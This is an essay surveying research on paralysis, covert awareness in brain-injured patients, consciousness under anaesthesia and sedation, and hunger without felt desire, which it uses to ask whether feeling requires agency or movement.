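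Being paralysed need not feel like anything in particular. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes what ten anaesthesia providers experienced when they took two muscle relaxants in turn, and *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a survey of such experiments, quotes some of the descriptions. Under the first drug, succinylcholine, the volunteers felt a profound heaviness throughout the body. The second, rocuronium, felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Presumably a person in that state discovers the paralysis only by trying to move. Many of the volunteers were still anxious, and one thought they were going to die, despite knowing exactly what was happening and why.

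Paralysis can make an awake person appear unconscious on brain measurements as well as to onlookers. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of six volunteers in three states: awake and able to move, awake and paralysed, and paralysed under deep sedation. They trained a program to tell ordinary waking from sedation, which it could do almost perfectly with several proposed measures of consciousness. Then they tested it on the recordings from the awake, paralysed state. With one well-regarded measure, which tracks how varied the signal is, the program classed every five-second segment as unaware. With another, the strength of the slow alpha rhythm, it was wrong only 7% of the time.

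The likely reason is that scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from muscles in the head and neck. The measure had partly been detecting muscle tone, which both sedation and a relaxant reduce. Six people is a small sample, but the first measure was wrong in all of them, and they were clearly awake, since they had been signalling with an isolated forearm. This matters for patients who wake during surgery, and it is also a reason not to infer from a brain recording that an immobile person feels nothing.

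### Covert responses to commands

Doctors know that a volunteer under curare was healthy an hour earlier, but after a severe brain injury they often can't tell whether a patient who never responds is paralysed, unconscious or both. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a test for awareness in *Science* that requires no muscles. Their patient was a 23-year-old woman who had been in a road accident five months earlier. She met the criteria for a vegetative state, in which people have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. While she lay in a brain scanner, they sometimes asked her to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. After the tennis instruction, the scans showed activity in her supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. After the house instruction, they showed activity in areas that people use to find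 their way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically, without her understanding or doing anything. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full thirty seconds of each trial, until they told her to rest, whereas automatic responses to words fade quickly. That is a good reply, and later work strengthened it. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others found that 5 of 54 patients could produce such activity on request. One of them imagined tennis for one answer and navigation for the other, and answered five of six questions about his family and past correctly. It is very hard to see how a reflex could do that. In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had thought vegetative for about twelve years, whether he was in pain, and his scan indicated that he was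 not.

Patients with cognitive motor dissociation can follow commands mentally but do not visibly respond to them. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 353 adults with brain injuries from six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside and also gave commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" during a brain scan, an electrical recording of the brain, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) followed them mentally.

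Slightly more than half of the 60 had already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of patients whom doctors consider unconscious are aware. The patients also weren't a random sample, because those tested long after their injury had survived it and reached a research hospital. The proportion of covert responders ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

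But the test misses many people. Among the 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 38% also responded on a scan or recording. In the studies that the centres used to check their methods, between 70% and 100% of healthy volunteers passed. Patients have to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the task for minutes, and their alertness may come and go. Bodien and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as good evidence and a negative one as weak evidence.

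The test's error rate matters less here than its requirement that patients do something on purpose. To pass, a patient has to imagine a tennis match for half a minute and then stop. Researchers use this mental action as evidence of consciousness, so every patient the test identifies is an agent of a sort. If some people feel pain but can no longer direct their thoughts, they will fail in the same way as people who feel nothing, and testing more patients will not reveal them.

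### Whether goal-directed thought dies out

Paralysis itself may put some people in that condition. The German psychologist Niels Birbaumer spent years training patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) to communicate through brain signals. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and in its last stages it can take away even eye movement, leaving the patient completely locked in. In 2008, Andrea Kübler and Birbaumer reviewed results from 35 patients, most with ALS. Patients at every earlier stage of paralysis could learn to control the equipment, and among them the degree of paralysis made no difference. None of the seven who were completely locked in could communicate even a reliable yes or no.

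Birbaumer explained this by extinction, the process by which a rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food no longer comes. He suggested that the same happens to thoughts. A completely locked-in man may want someone to turn him over and at first intend to ask. But his thoughts never lead to anyone turning him over, except by chance, and eventually he stops forming such intentions. Birbaumer also pointed to experiments on rats paralysed with curare and kept on ventilators. The laboratory that first reported that these rats could learn to control their heart rate for a reward had later failed to replicate the result.

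The hypothesis is about goal-directed thinking, and it doesn't imply that the patients stop feeling. If it were true, a patient who still felt pains and itches after losing all intention would be a far better test of whether feeling requires agency than Bauby or Smith, but we would have no way of asking what that patient felt. The patients might instead have failed because they were asleep during sessions, because the disease had impaired their thinking, or because the electrodes were picking up the wrong signal. Extinction in animals is also seldom the loss of an ability, since a rat that has stopped pressing a lever for food soon starts again when the food returns.

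Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported the most informative case in *Nature Communications* in 2022. Their patient, a man in his thirties with ALS, had asked for another means of communication while he could still move his eyes. In 2019 surgeons placed two small grids of electrodes in the parts of his brain that control movement. For nearly three months the researchers asked him to imagine or attempt movements, but they got no usable signal. They then played him a tone that rose and fell with the firing of cells near the electrodes and asked him to match it to a target, which he learned to do within days. This let him spell at roughly one letter a minute. A computer read out groups of letters, then the letters in the group he chose, and he answered by holding the tone high for yes or low for no.

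He used the system to say what he wanted. He asked for soup and for curry with potatoes, though he took food through a tube. He also asked for an album by the band Tool, played loud. He told his carers how to position his head and that he wanted socks but no shirt. He wrote to his young son, "I love my cool son", and asked whether the boy would like to watch a film with him. His spelling was intelligible on 44 of the 107 days he tried.

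The field's history is one reason for caution. In 2019 *PLOS Biology* retracted a paper by Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others that reported yes-or-no answers from four completely locked-in patients. The German Research Foundation had criticised the paper's data and analysis, though both men disputed the criticisms. The 2022 result is easier to believe than a series of yes-or-no answers, because specific requests spelled out letter by letter are very unlikely to arise by chance.

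The man had lost every visible movement but still had likes, plans and preferences about clothing, so complete paralysis does not always extinguish goal-directed thought. The case is weaker evidence against the claim that it sometimes does, because he had not gone many years without reward. He was still communicating with his eyes in early 2018 and began to spell with the implant in the summer of 2019. His early failure and rapid success with the tone could suggest that he needed to find that his efforts had an effect, as one would expect from Birbaumer's account. They could equally mean that the researchers had been looking for the wrong signal.

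### Theories that tie perception to movement

Sensorimotor theories hold that perceiving consists in, or at least requires, a practical grasp of how sensations change as one moves. Noë's model is a blind person who finds their way around a cluttered room by tapping, and he argues that all perception is like touch in this respect. On this view, a tomato on a table looks like a round object with a back, rather than a red disc, because the viewer knows in practice how its appearance would change if they walked around it.

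Aizawa (2006), in *Understanding the embodiment of perception*, takes Noë to be making the constitutive claim that exercising bodily skills is part of what perceptual experience is. If so, a person who could exercise no bodily skill would perceive nothing. Smith could not move his eyes, but he could still see when his colleagues lifted his eyelids, although he saw double. *Consciousness* (Aizawa, 2010) raises the same objection to Noë's broader claim that consciousness depends on a whole organism in action, not only on its brain.

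Noë can reply that paralysed people still have the know-how, which seems to mean that the volunteers are no counterexample. But this reply keeps his claim about skills while giving up much of his claim about action. If know-how is enough, then an organism can perceive while it is not acting, and the know-how may be stored entirely in the brain.

Researchers have also used paralysed volunteers to study how trying to move the eyes affects sight. When someone tries to look left but the eyes stay still, the image on the retina does not change. John Stevens and colleagues reported in 1976 that the scene still seemed to shift in the direction of the attempt. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues returned to the question in *Visual Experiences during Paralysis*, asking six volunteers to look back and forth between the faces of two investigators. An apparent shift of this kind suggests that the brain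 uses its own commands to the eyes to work out where things are. That fits Noë's view, but it shows only that an attempt can alter what someone sees, and the volunteers went on seeing between attempts.

Prinz describes a more demanding version of the sensorimotor view, on which a sensation is made up of a range of possible movements. This version implies that stopping the brain processes behind movement would cause "experiential blindness", in which a person with working eyes sees nothing. Curare cannot test this, because it leaves those processes running. Noë thought he had found such blindness in people wearing lenses that swap left and right, since their old habits of movement no longer fit what reaches their eyes. Prinz replies that the wearers never say they are blind. They see a normal but reversed scene when they stand still, and after throwing something in the wrong direction, they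 use what they saw to correct the next throw. The lenses disrupt the fit between sight and movement without removing sight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sight consists of that fit.

### The enactivist reply

Enactivism is broader than the sensorimotor theory, and not all enactivists tie consciousness to movement. *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception* notes that several writers consider it misleading to call the sensorimotor theory "enactive". The older enactivist idea starts from the way a cell or an animal keeps itself alive, by constantly rebuilding its parts and regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Cosmelli and Thompson's *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2012) describes consciousness on this view as a process of life-regulation that involves the whole body interacting with its environment. Dreaming and remembering also count as self-regulation,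 so a lack of visible movement is not a problem for this view.

Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, use the syndrome to choose between these approaches. Patients can hardly move but their minds remain largely intact, so anyone who says that the mind depends on the body has to explain what the body still contributes. They argue that a sensorimotor theorist either can't explain it or has to say that the body mattered in the past, when the patient acquired the skills. They object similarly to the theory of extended cognition, which holds that tools outside the head can be parts of a mind. They think enactivism does better. It defines a body as an autonomous system, one that maintains itself, and cognition as "sense-making", in which a creature deals with things according to what they mean for it. Neither requires movement, and they conclude that the relevant forms of agency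 do not disappear with paralysis.

Counting sense-making as agency does answer the objection from paralysis. Bauby's heart, glands and immune system were still keeping him alive, and an itch or a mouth full of saliva still mattered to him. But "agency" now covers much more than trying or intending, and how much the reply explains depends on what counts as sense-making. If digesting food and fighting infection are enough, a patient in the deepest coma has it too, so it can't be what distinguishes Bauby from someone who feels nothing. If things must matter to the creature in the way the saliva mattered to Bauby, then sense-making already includes something very like feeling, and we should expect it to survive wherever feeling does.

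An enactivist could coherently say that self-maintenance is necessary but not sufficient for feeling. Studies of paralysed people could neither refute nor support this position, because all of the people studied are alive.

A brainstem stroke and curare both interrupt the path from the brain to the muscles but leave most of the brain activity that precedes movement intact. Bauby could still plan his next paragraph, unlike the imaginary Sam after his planning region is disabled, and none of these patients had lost the will to act. Because paralysis prevents movement but spares trying, planning and mental action, it refutes only the claim that feeling needs bodily movement.

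## People under sedation and anaesthesia

Unlike muscle relaxants, anaesthetics act on the brain, so they can take away the inclination to do something about pain, which paralysed people keep. They may also take away the pain itself. When a patient lies still and says nothing, it is hard to tell whether they still feel pain.

### Four things a drug can take away

Patients whom doctors describe as "under" anaesthesia can be in different states. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) distinguishes three things that usually go together: having any experience, experiencing one's surroundings, and responding to them. Memory of the experience is a fourth.

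Researchers use the term connected consciousness for experience of one's surroundings, including what a surgeon is doing to one's body. Dreaming is disconnected consciousness, because the dreamer's experiences depend little or not at all on the surroundings. A dreaming patient has lost both awareness of the room and the ability to respond to it, while the volunteers who took curare lost only the ability to respond. A patient who chats through a minor procedure under sedation and later remembers none of it may have lost only the memory. Connection to the surroundings is not fully separable from consciousness, because a person must be conscious to experience them.

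An anaesthetic can keep a patient from experiencing surgery either by stopping all experience or by preventing the patient from perceiving their surroundings. A patient who dreams of a beach during the operation is unaware of the surgery but still conscious.

### The isolated forearm technique

In the 1970s an anaesthetist named Tunstall devised a way to ask patients during an operation whether they were awake. It uses a cuff around one arm, as did the later experiments on paralysed volunteers. The protocol of the University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* study describes a modern version.

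Staff give the anaesthetic, inflate a blood-pressure cuff around one forearm until it stops the blood flow, and then inject the muscle relaxant through the other arm. The relaxant reaches the rest of the body but not the isolated hand. Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand". Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher asks again, then gives other commands for up to two minutes. Afterwards, staff use a monitor to confirm that the relaxant has not paralysed the hand. They deflate the cuff after twenty minutes because an arm cannot go without blood for much longer.

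In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues used the technique on 260 adults having routine anaesthetics at six sites. Twelve of them (4.6%) responded after the tube went in, and five of the twelve signalled with a second squeeze that they were in pain. The responders' average age was 39, compared with 51 for the others. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

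Earlier studies found much higher rates. Chauhan and Khan cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (about 35%) responded at some point. Those studies varied widely, and *Making brain monitoring routine* points out that research with the technique has often used deliberately low doses of anaesthetic. The 4.6% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary practice, but it covers only the minutes around when the tube was inserted, and Sanders and colleagues consider it conservative.

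Because the responders in 2017 were young, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues studied 338 patients aged 18 to 40. Thirty-seven of them (11%) responded after the tube went in: 31 of the 232 women (13%) and 6 of the 106 men (6%). The University of Sydney's announcement, *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), said women were three times more likely to respond. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 2.7, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 7.6, and the raw rates differ by a factor of about two. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in had less than half the odds of responding, compared with those who received a single dose beforehand.

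The researchers also asked patients to squeeze twice if they were in pain, and about half of the responders did. Nobody remembered the commands afterwards, though one patient clearly recalled the surgery.

### What a squeeze shows

An unconscious patient's arm may jerk when a surgeon cuts, because reflexes in the spinal cord can move it without involving the parts of the brain that understand speech. To squeeze on request, however, the patient has to hear the words, understand them and make the requested movement with the correct hand.

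Some patients may have squeezed without understanding the command. Lennertz and colleagues sometimes spoke a nonsense statement instead of a command. Thirteen patients responded to the command and not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. The remaining twenty responders presumably moved after both. Those twenty may have half understood and squeezed because they knew that someone would ask them to, or the sound of a voice may have triggered a meaningless movement.

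The question about pain gives better evidence, because a patient who squeezed at the sound of any voice would have no reason to squeeze twice when someone mentioned pain. Asking for two squeezes if the patient is comfortable would be a useful check. The most natural interpretation is that most of these patients felt something, if only briefly. The brain might process a conditional request without any experience, as it processes some sights in blindsight, but people with blindsight can say that they see nothing, whereas these patients signalled that they were in pain.

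A hand that stays still is harder to interpret. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, considers this the technique's most useful result. He argues that a patient who moves neither spontaneously nor in response to repeated commands is certainly adequately anaesthetised, however low the dose. This may be a sound rule for deciding whether to give more anaesthetic, but an unresponsive patient may still feel something. A dreaming patient would not hear the command. A patient too drowsy to understand speech would not obey it either, but could still be in pain, since pain probably does not require understanding speech. Babies feel pain before they can understand speech. A patient might also understand the command but lack the will to comply.

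### Patients who answer but do not call for help

Donna Penner twitched her foot three times to get the surgical team's attention. Patients in isolated forearm studies have a hand free, and some are in pain, yet Pandit reports that they seldom use the hand to alert anyone. They do move their fingers when asked. A systematic review found jerky movements in about 11% of cases, and these did not always coincide with anything painful.

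By contrast, patients who have had no muscle relaxant often grimace or jerk a limb when the surgeon cuts under light anaesthesia, but Pandit knows of no report of one obeying a spoken command. Two studies tested 300 such patients in total, and none responded.

The forearm patients may be aware but not distressed, and so have no reason to call for help. Pandit notes that they show no later anxiety, even if they remember the commands. But about half of the responders in the two large studies signalled pain. They may have felt pain without minding it, as some people on morphine report, and anaesthetists often give opioids during surgery. Half of the responders in the 2017 study showed signs of bodily stress, compared with 2.4% of the other patients. This is weak evidence of distress, because people with pain asymbolia show similar signs.

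Another interpretation is that the patients do mind the pain but have lost initiative. They can carry out an action that someone else proposes, but they do not think of one themselves or do not start it. If so, they would be closer than anyone with locked-in syndrome to suffering without acting on it. They would still have some agency, because they understand a request and act on it, but they would have lost the ability to form a plan in response to pain.

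The evidence does not clearly favour either interpretation, and there are more ordinary explanations. Researchers tell patients beforehand to expect commands, so a patient may be waiting for the next one. The commands also come so often that patients have little time to do anything else. Pandit himself expects patients would occasionally move unprompted if researchers left them alone. Researchers could test this by telling patients before surgery to squeeze whenever they feel pain, then saying nothing during the operation. If patients who had squeezed only on request now squeezed unprompted, they would not have lost their initiative.

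Pandit's own explanation draws on the work of the anatomist Ray Guillery. When a surgeon cuts, centres low in the brain start a movement at once and send a copy of the command to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If feedback from the body confirms the movement, the cortex can stay quiet. If nothing moved, the mismatch between command and feedback rouses it. A patient without relaxant jerks a leg and sleeps on, while a completely paralysed patient may become fully awake and terrified. A patient with one hand free becomes alert enough to follow an instruction, and following it relieves the mismatch. Pandit admits that he devised the theory after the results were known, that it makes no testable prediction of its own, and that the patients' preparation might explain the same differences.

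Guillery believed that consciousness arises from movement. Pandit's version of the theory still allows people to feel without acting, because it requires the brain to issue commands for movement but doesn't require the body to carry them out. In this version, a patient's failure to move in response to those commands makes consciousness more likely.

### Accidental awareness

The largest study of people who woke during surgery is the UK's *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014). It collected patients' own reports and put the rate at about 1 in 19,600 anaesthetics. According to Pandit, who helped to lead the audit, the rate was about 1 in 8,000 with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without one.

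Pandit takes this seventeenfold difference as evidence that paralysis itself rouses the brain. A simpler explanation, which needs no new theory of consciousness, is that anaesthetists give more anaesthetic when they see a half-awake patient move, and paralysed patients can't move. Both explanations may be partly right.

In a chapter of the audit's report, Pandit, Wang and Andrade describe what patients went through in 141 cases that the audit judged at least possible. In about half, the patient recalled a few isolated details in a neutral way, and in about half the patient was distressed at the time. Distress was especially likely with pain or paralysis. Pandit adds that patients found paralysis worse than pain because pain was familiar, while being unable to move was new to them and made them feel entombed. Patients who understood what was happening seemed to suffer less.

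Pandit and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 46 cases in which patients remembered waking. Of these patients, 67% had tried to communicate and 46% had felt pain. Like Donna Penner, those who tried to communicate still had the urge to act.

Such reports come from the unusual patients who remember. Researchers who interview patients after surgery, instead of waiting for them to come forward, find awareness in one or two of every thousand. Researchers using the isolated forearm technique find it in about 46 of every thousand.

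### Experiences that leave no memory

Much of that gap is probably due to forgetting. Pandit and colleagues describe studies in which volunteers took anaesthetic drugs in doses low enough to let them converse. A volunteer might recognise a word from a few minutes earlier but be unable to recall it once fully awake. The drug left experience, response and short-term memory intact but prevented a lasting memory.

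Midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, is well known for this effect. Doctors give it before surgery and during procedures such as endoscopy, and patients who answered questions throughout may remember nothing afterwards. It may also reduce dream recall. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) cites a study in which 10.9% of children who had ketamine alone recalled a dream, compared with 4.4% of those who also had midazolam. The drug may have prevented dreams or only the memory of them. In adults, four studies found that drugs of this type reduced dream recall, and seven found no clear difference.

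Some memories of being aware under anaesthesia return only days or weeks later. In one study, interviewers identified six cases in the recovery unit, seven more one to three days later, and another five after one or two weeks. A patient who says on the first day that nothing happened may therefore be wrong. Memories can also influence people who never recall them. Patients who heard the word "tractor" under anaesthesia were more likely to say it later when asked for a word beginning with "tra", even though they didn't remember hearing it. The brain may have registered the word unconsciously, so this effect is not evidence of experience.

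Patients who squeezed twice for pain probably felt it and then forgot, even though almost none of them reported it afterwards. A toothache hurts even if the person has forgotten it a year later, and there is no obvious reason why forgetting within an hour should be different. Lasting memory therefore does not seem necessary for feeling. The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses, because a squeeze requires the patient to respond at the time and a later report requires the patient to remember.

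### Dreams and ketamine

Sikka and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of dreaming under anaesthesia, with nearly 88,000 participants. In large clinical trials, 3% to 8% of patients recalled a dream. In experiments with volunteers, the figure was often 40% to 80%, probably because researchers woke people in quiet surroundings and asked about dreams at once. Most of the dreams were pleasant and were about ordinary things such as family, work and holidays. Patients who dreamed were no more likely than others to have been aware of the surgery.

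In *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues gave healthy men propofol, a common anaesthetic, or the sedative dexmedetomidine until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. Most reported having had experiences while unresponsive. In a similar study, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, 4 of 11 people reported such experiences after propofol, 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine and 5 of 11 after sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. None reported any awareness of the room.

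A pleasant dream has valence, so these people were sentient while unable to respond to anything around them. It is less clear whether they had also lost agency. Trying to do something in a dream, such as finding a lost suitcase, could count as mental action. Dreams under propofol tend to be simple and static, which suggests that at least some involve little effort to do anything. Sikka and colleagues list agency among the features that future questionnaires should record, so there is not yet much systematic evidence. It is also uncertain when the dreams happen. Some may occur just before waking, when much of the drug's effect has gone.

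Ketamine gives the clearest examples of disconnected consciousness. Most anaesthetics slow the brain's activity, but ketamine leaves the cortex active while disrupting communication between its regions. Patients often describe floating, intense colours or leaving their bodies. Sikka and colleagues describe an experiment in which all six people given ketamine reported dreams on waking, while none of the six given propofol or the six given xenon did. Chauhan and Khan conclude that stillness is an especially poor sign of unconsciousness under ketamine, though they do not claim that every unresponsive patient on the drug is having experiences.

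### What brain recordings can detect

In the experiment with ketamine, propofol and xenon, researchers also sent a magnetic pulse through the skull and measured how complex the brain's electrical response was. This test needs no cooperation from the patient. The response was about as complex under ketamine as in waking people, and much simpler under the other two drugs. This fits the dream reports perfectly, but all the dreamers had taken ketamine, so the test may have detected the drug's effects rather than dreaming.

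A better design compares people on the same drug. Casey and colleagues, whose work Sikka and colleagues summarise, repeatedly woke volunteers from sedation with dexmedetomidine or propofol and asked what they had been experiencing. They examined brain activity in the twenty seconds before each awakening. When volunteers had been dreaming, their brains showed more slow waves towards the front, and less fast activity in some regions, than when they had been aware of the room. The most consistent sign of disconnection from the surroundings was a loss of information flow from the front of the brain to the back. Other measures, including how unpredictable the signal was, changed when volunteers reported no experience at all. In a related experiment, the brains of disconnected volunteers no longer responded differently to an odd tone in a series of identical ones.

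These differences are between groups of recordings, and doctors cannot yet use them to tell whether a particular patient is dreaming. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* found that two measures of complexity distinguished propofol sedation from wakefulness. Within sedation, however, the measures did not differ according to whether people reported an experience, which they did after the great majority of awakenings. Chauhan and Khan say that no bedside monitor can reliably distinguish disconnected experience from unconsciousness.

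Ordinary monitors do not reliably detect connected consciousness either. In the 2017 study, the average reading after intubation was 52 in responders and 43 in the others, but the two groups' readings overlapped widely. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* describes occasional patients who squeezed on command while electrodes on the forehead showed the pattern of adequate anaesthesia. Ketamine can raise a monitor's reading while deepening the anaesthesia.

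Researchers may develop better measures, but they have to calibrate them against some other sign of consciousness. Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024), in *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, scanned 25 volunteers under propofol and compared the ten who answered questions with hand movements with the fifteen who did not. This can show how people who answer differ from those who don't, but any volunteer who felt something and did not answer is in the wrong group. Casey and colleagues relied on reports after waking, so a volunteer who forgot an experience would count as having had none. By the time Halder and colleagues sedated their volunteers, the cuff was off and the hand was paralysed too, so nobody could check whether the volunteers were unconscious. All six later remembered nothing, but propofol impairs memory. If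 someone under anaesthesia felt pain, could not respond and later forgot it, all of these studies would class that person as unresponsive or unconscious, and so would a monitor based on them.

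## Hunger, wanting and the loss of drive

Anaesthetics weaken the will to act, but they also cloud awareness. Some brain injuries take away a person's hunger, or nearly all of their drive, yet leave them awake and able to answer questions. Of all the people doctors have studied, these patients come closest to being conscious while wanting nothing.

### Whether hunger includes a pull towards food

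Colin Klein treats pain as a command to protect the body and hunger as a command to eat. He groups hunger with thirst, itch, breathlessness, the need to urinate and the feeling of being too hot or too cold. The body keeps many of its internal conditions steady automatically, but sometimes the person has to act. On Klein's account, thirst is a command to drink. It motivates a person to drink, which ends the shortage of water that caused the thirst.

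Feelings like hunger and thirst are more flexible than reflexes because people can plan around them. Someone who is very hungry and slightly thirsty may still go to the river first if there is a lion near the berries. The hunger keeps motivating them to eat, which is also useful because people who could dismiss their hunger at will might starve.

Klein and Manolo Martínez also developed a general test for whether a signal is a command. A signal works like a command if many different conditions set it off and all of them call for the same response. It works like a statement of fact if one kind of condition sets it off and the best response varies with the circumstances. Itches count as commands because they have many causes but scratching helps with most of them. People learn little about their blood from feeling breathless. They feel it when carbon dioxide builds up, and few of them know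 that this is the cause, but all of them know that they need to breathe.

If Klein is right, hunger always includes a pull towards food, except perhaps in someone who no longer cares about their body. He explains pain asymbolia by the same loss of care. A feverish person who feels hungry but cannot face a meal is not a clear counterexample, since nausea may outweigh the pull.

Stevenson and Boutelle (2024), in *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, define hunger as the desire to eat, so hunger without desire is impossible by definition. They think that bodily cues, such as a rumbling stomach or tiredness, and time cues, such as knowing it is lunchtime, probably have no built-in meaning. On their account, people eat many enjoyable meals after such cues during childhood and so learn that any food would be good when the cues occur. Hunger for a particular food arises when its smell brings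 back a memory of eating it and the person briefly relives some of the pleasure. The strongest form of this hunger is a craving.

On this account, learning connects the sensations of an empty stomach to the pull towards food. Someone who had never learned the connection could feel their stomach rumble and have no inclination to eat. Learning probably doesn't explain the whole connection, because newborn babies cry and search for the breast before they have had many meals to learn from. Even if it did, a rumble is a fairly neutral sensation, and it is much harder to imagine feeling the gnawing, unpleasant part of hunger without wanting it to stop.

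### The patient who never said he was hungry

In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. The tissue included much of the hippocampus, which is needed to form lasting memories of events, and the amygdala, which helps give things emotional significance. Afterwards he could form very few new memories. People who worked with him also noticed that he rarely mentioned pain, hunger or thirst, and he never complained when testing sessions ran well past mealtimes.

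Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985), in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, tested whether his memory loss explained this. They measured his sensitivity to painful heat, asked him about hunger and thirst before and after meals, and compared him with five other people with severe amnesia. According to Stevenson and Boutelle, he rated himself for six days on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. His ratings stayed at around 50 whether or not he had just eaten, while all eight comparison participants reported feeling fuller after a meal. The researchers once offered him a second main meal almost immediately after the first. He ate all of it except the salad, and his rating rose from 50 to 75.

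Hebben and colleagues concluded that information about his internal states was less available or less accessible to him than to other people. He may have felt no hunger, or he may have felt it but been unable to identify it. His ratings fit either explanation, because someone who felt neither hungry nor full would choose the middle of the scale, and so would someone who could not tell. The rise to 75 suggests that he understood the scale and that a very full stomach did produce some feeling in him, so his sensations may have been dulled rather than absent. But that was a single rating, after an unusually large amount of food.

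Researchers also disagree about the cause. Hebben and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the amygdala, since H.M. was worse at reporting his internal states than his amnesia could explain. Stevenson and Boutelle emphasize memory more. They argue that H.M. could not recall enjoying food, had lost some of his knowledge of what the signals from his stomach meant, and could not use the memory of a recent meal to keep thoughts of food out of his mind.

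Memory loss seems to explain why he ate twice. *A Role for Memory for What Has Been Eaten* describes two other patients with severe amnesia who usually forgot that they had just had a meal. On three occasions each, they readily ate a second lunch that researchers offered them 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Yet in other research, amnesic patients who would eat several meals still liked a food less after eating it, although they did not remember eating it, so some effects of a meal on appetite survive without memory. Memory loss explains H.M.'s flat ratings less well, because people do not ordinarily need to remember lunch to notice that they are full, and because he was also poor at identifying painful heat.

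H.M. had some appetite, although he is sometimes thought to have had none. He ate what he was given but left the salad, enjoyed crossword puzzles, and was glad that research on him helped other people. His case is evidence that a person can eat, and have preferences about food, with little or no felt hunger. The reverse case, hunger without a pull towards food, would be someone who reported strong hunger but was indifferent to dinner.

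### Drugs that reduce appetite

Millions of people now take semaglutide or similar drugs, which imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. People who take them generally report less hunger and fewer cravings, feel full sooner and eat less. Many say that their constant thoughts about food, or "food noise", have gone. They are still awake and alert, and nobody doubts that they would feel a burn, so consciousness evidently does not depend on a strong appetite for food.

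The drugs provide weaker evidence about whether feeling and wanting can separate, because they usually reduce both the feeling of hunger and the desire to eat. We would expect this if the desire to eat is part of hunger, but also if the drugs act on two separate things. Nausea, a common side effect, also puts people off food. A patient who said that their hunger was as strong and unpleasant as ever but no longer made them want to eat would be more informative. People on these drugs also still want many things, often including some food.

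### Liking food without seeking it

Research on rats comes closer to separating the two. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that popular accounts often link with pleasure. When researchers destroy most of the cells that supply it to the front of the brain, rats ignore food and water and will starve unless someone feeds them, even though they can still walk, chew and swallow. An obvious explanation is that food no longer gives them pleasure.

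Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested this explanation by putting liquids directly into rats' mouths and filming their reactions. A normal rat makes rhythmic tongue movements and licks its paws when given sugar water, and gapes when given something bitter. Human babies similarly lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine on the first day of life. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) sets out what the rival theories predict. If rats without dopamine are too sluggish to respond to anything, they should react less to every taste. If they have lost pleasure, the balance should shift from positive reactions towards gaping. Neither happened, and the rats' reactions were essentially normal.

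Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, repeated the test on rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas. These rats also reacted normally to sugar and to quinine. They learned to dislike a taste paired with illness, and diazepam (Valium) increased their positive reactions, as it does in other rats. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" food but not for "liking" it. By "wanting" they mean a process that makes a particular thing attractive, so that the animal approaches it.

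The loss can be narrow. In an experiment by other researchers, drugs that block dopamine did not reduce how much sugar solution rat pups swallowed when it flowed into their mouths through a tube. But the drugs did reduce how much the pups drank when they lay in the solution and had to lower their heads and lap. Berridge and Robinson infer that an animal has to "want" the food again before each lick.

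Wanting and liking also diverge in healthy people, though less dramatically. In studies that Stevenson and Boutelle describe, hungry participants looked at snacks and rated how much they wanted them, then tasted a morsel of each and rated how much they liked it. When they repeated this after a filling lunch, their desire for the snacks had fallen much more than their enjoyment of the taste.

### What a rat's face can show

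The reactions of Berridge's rats measure something different from how much an animal will eat. *Ingestive Classics*, from SSIB, a society of researchers on eating and drinking, describes rats that learned to avoid sugar after researchers paired it with lithium chloride, lactose or an electric shock. All avoided it to a similar degree, but only the lithium chloride group gaped at the taste. The others kept licking and swallowing when the sugar was in their mouths.

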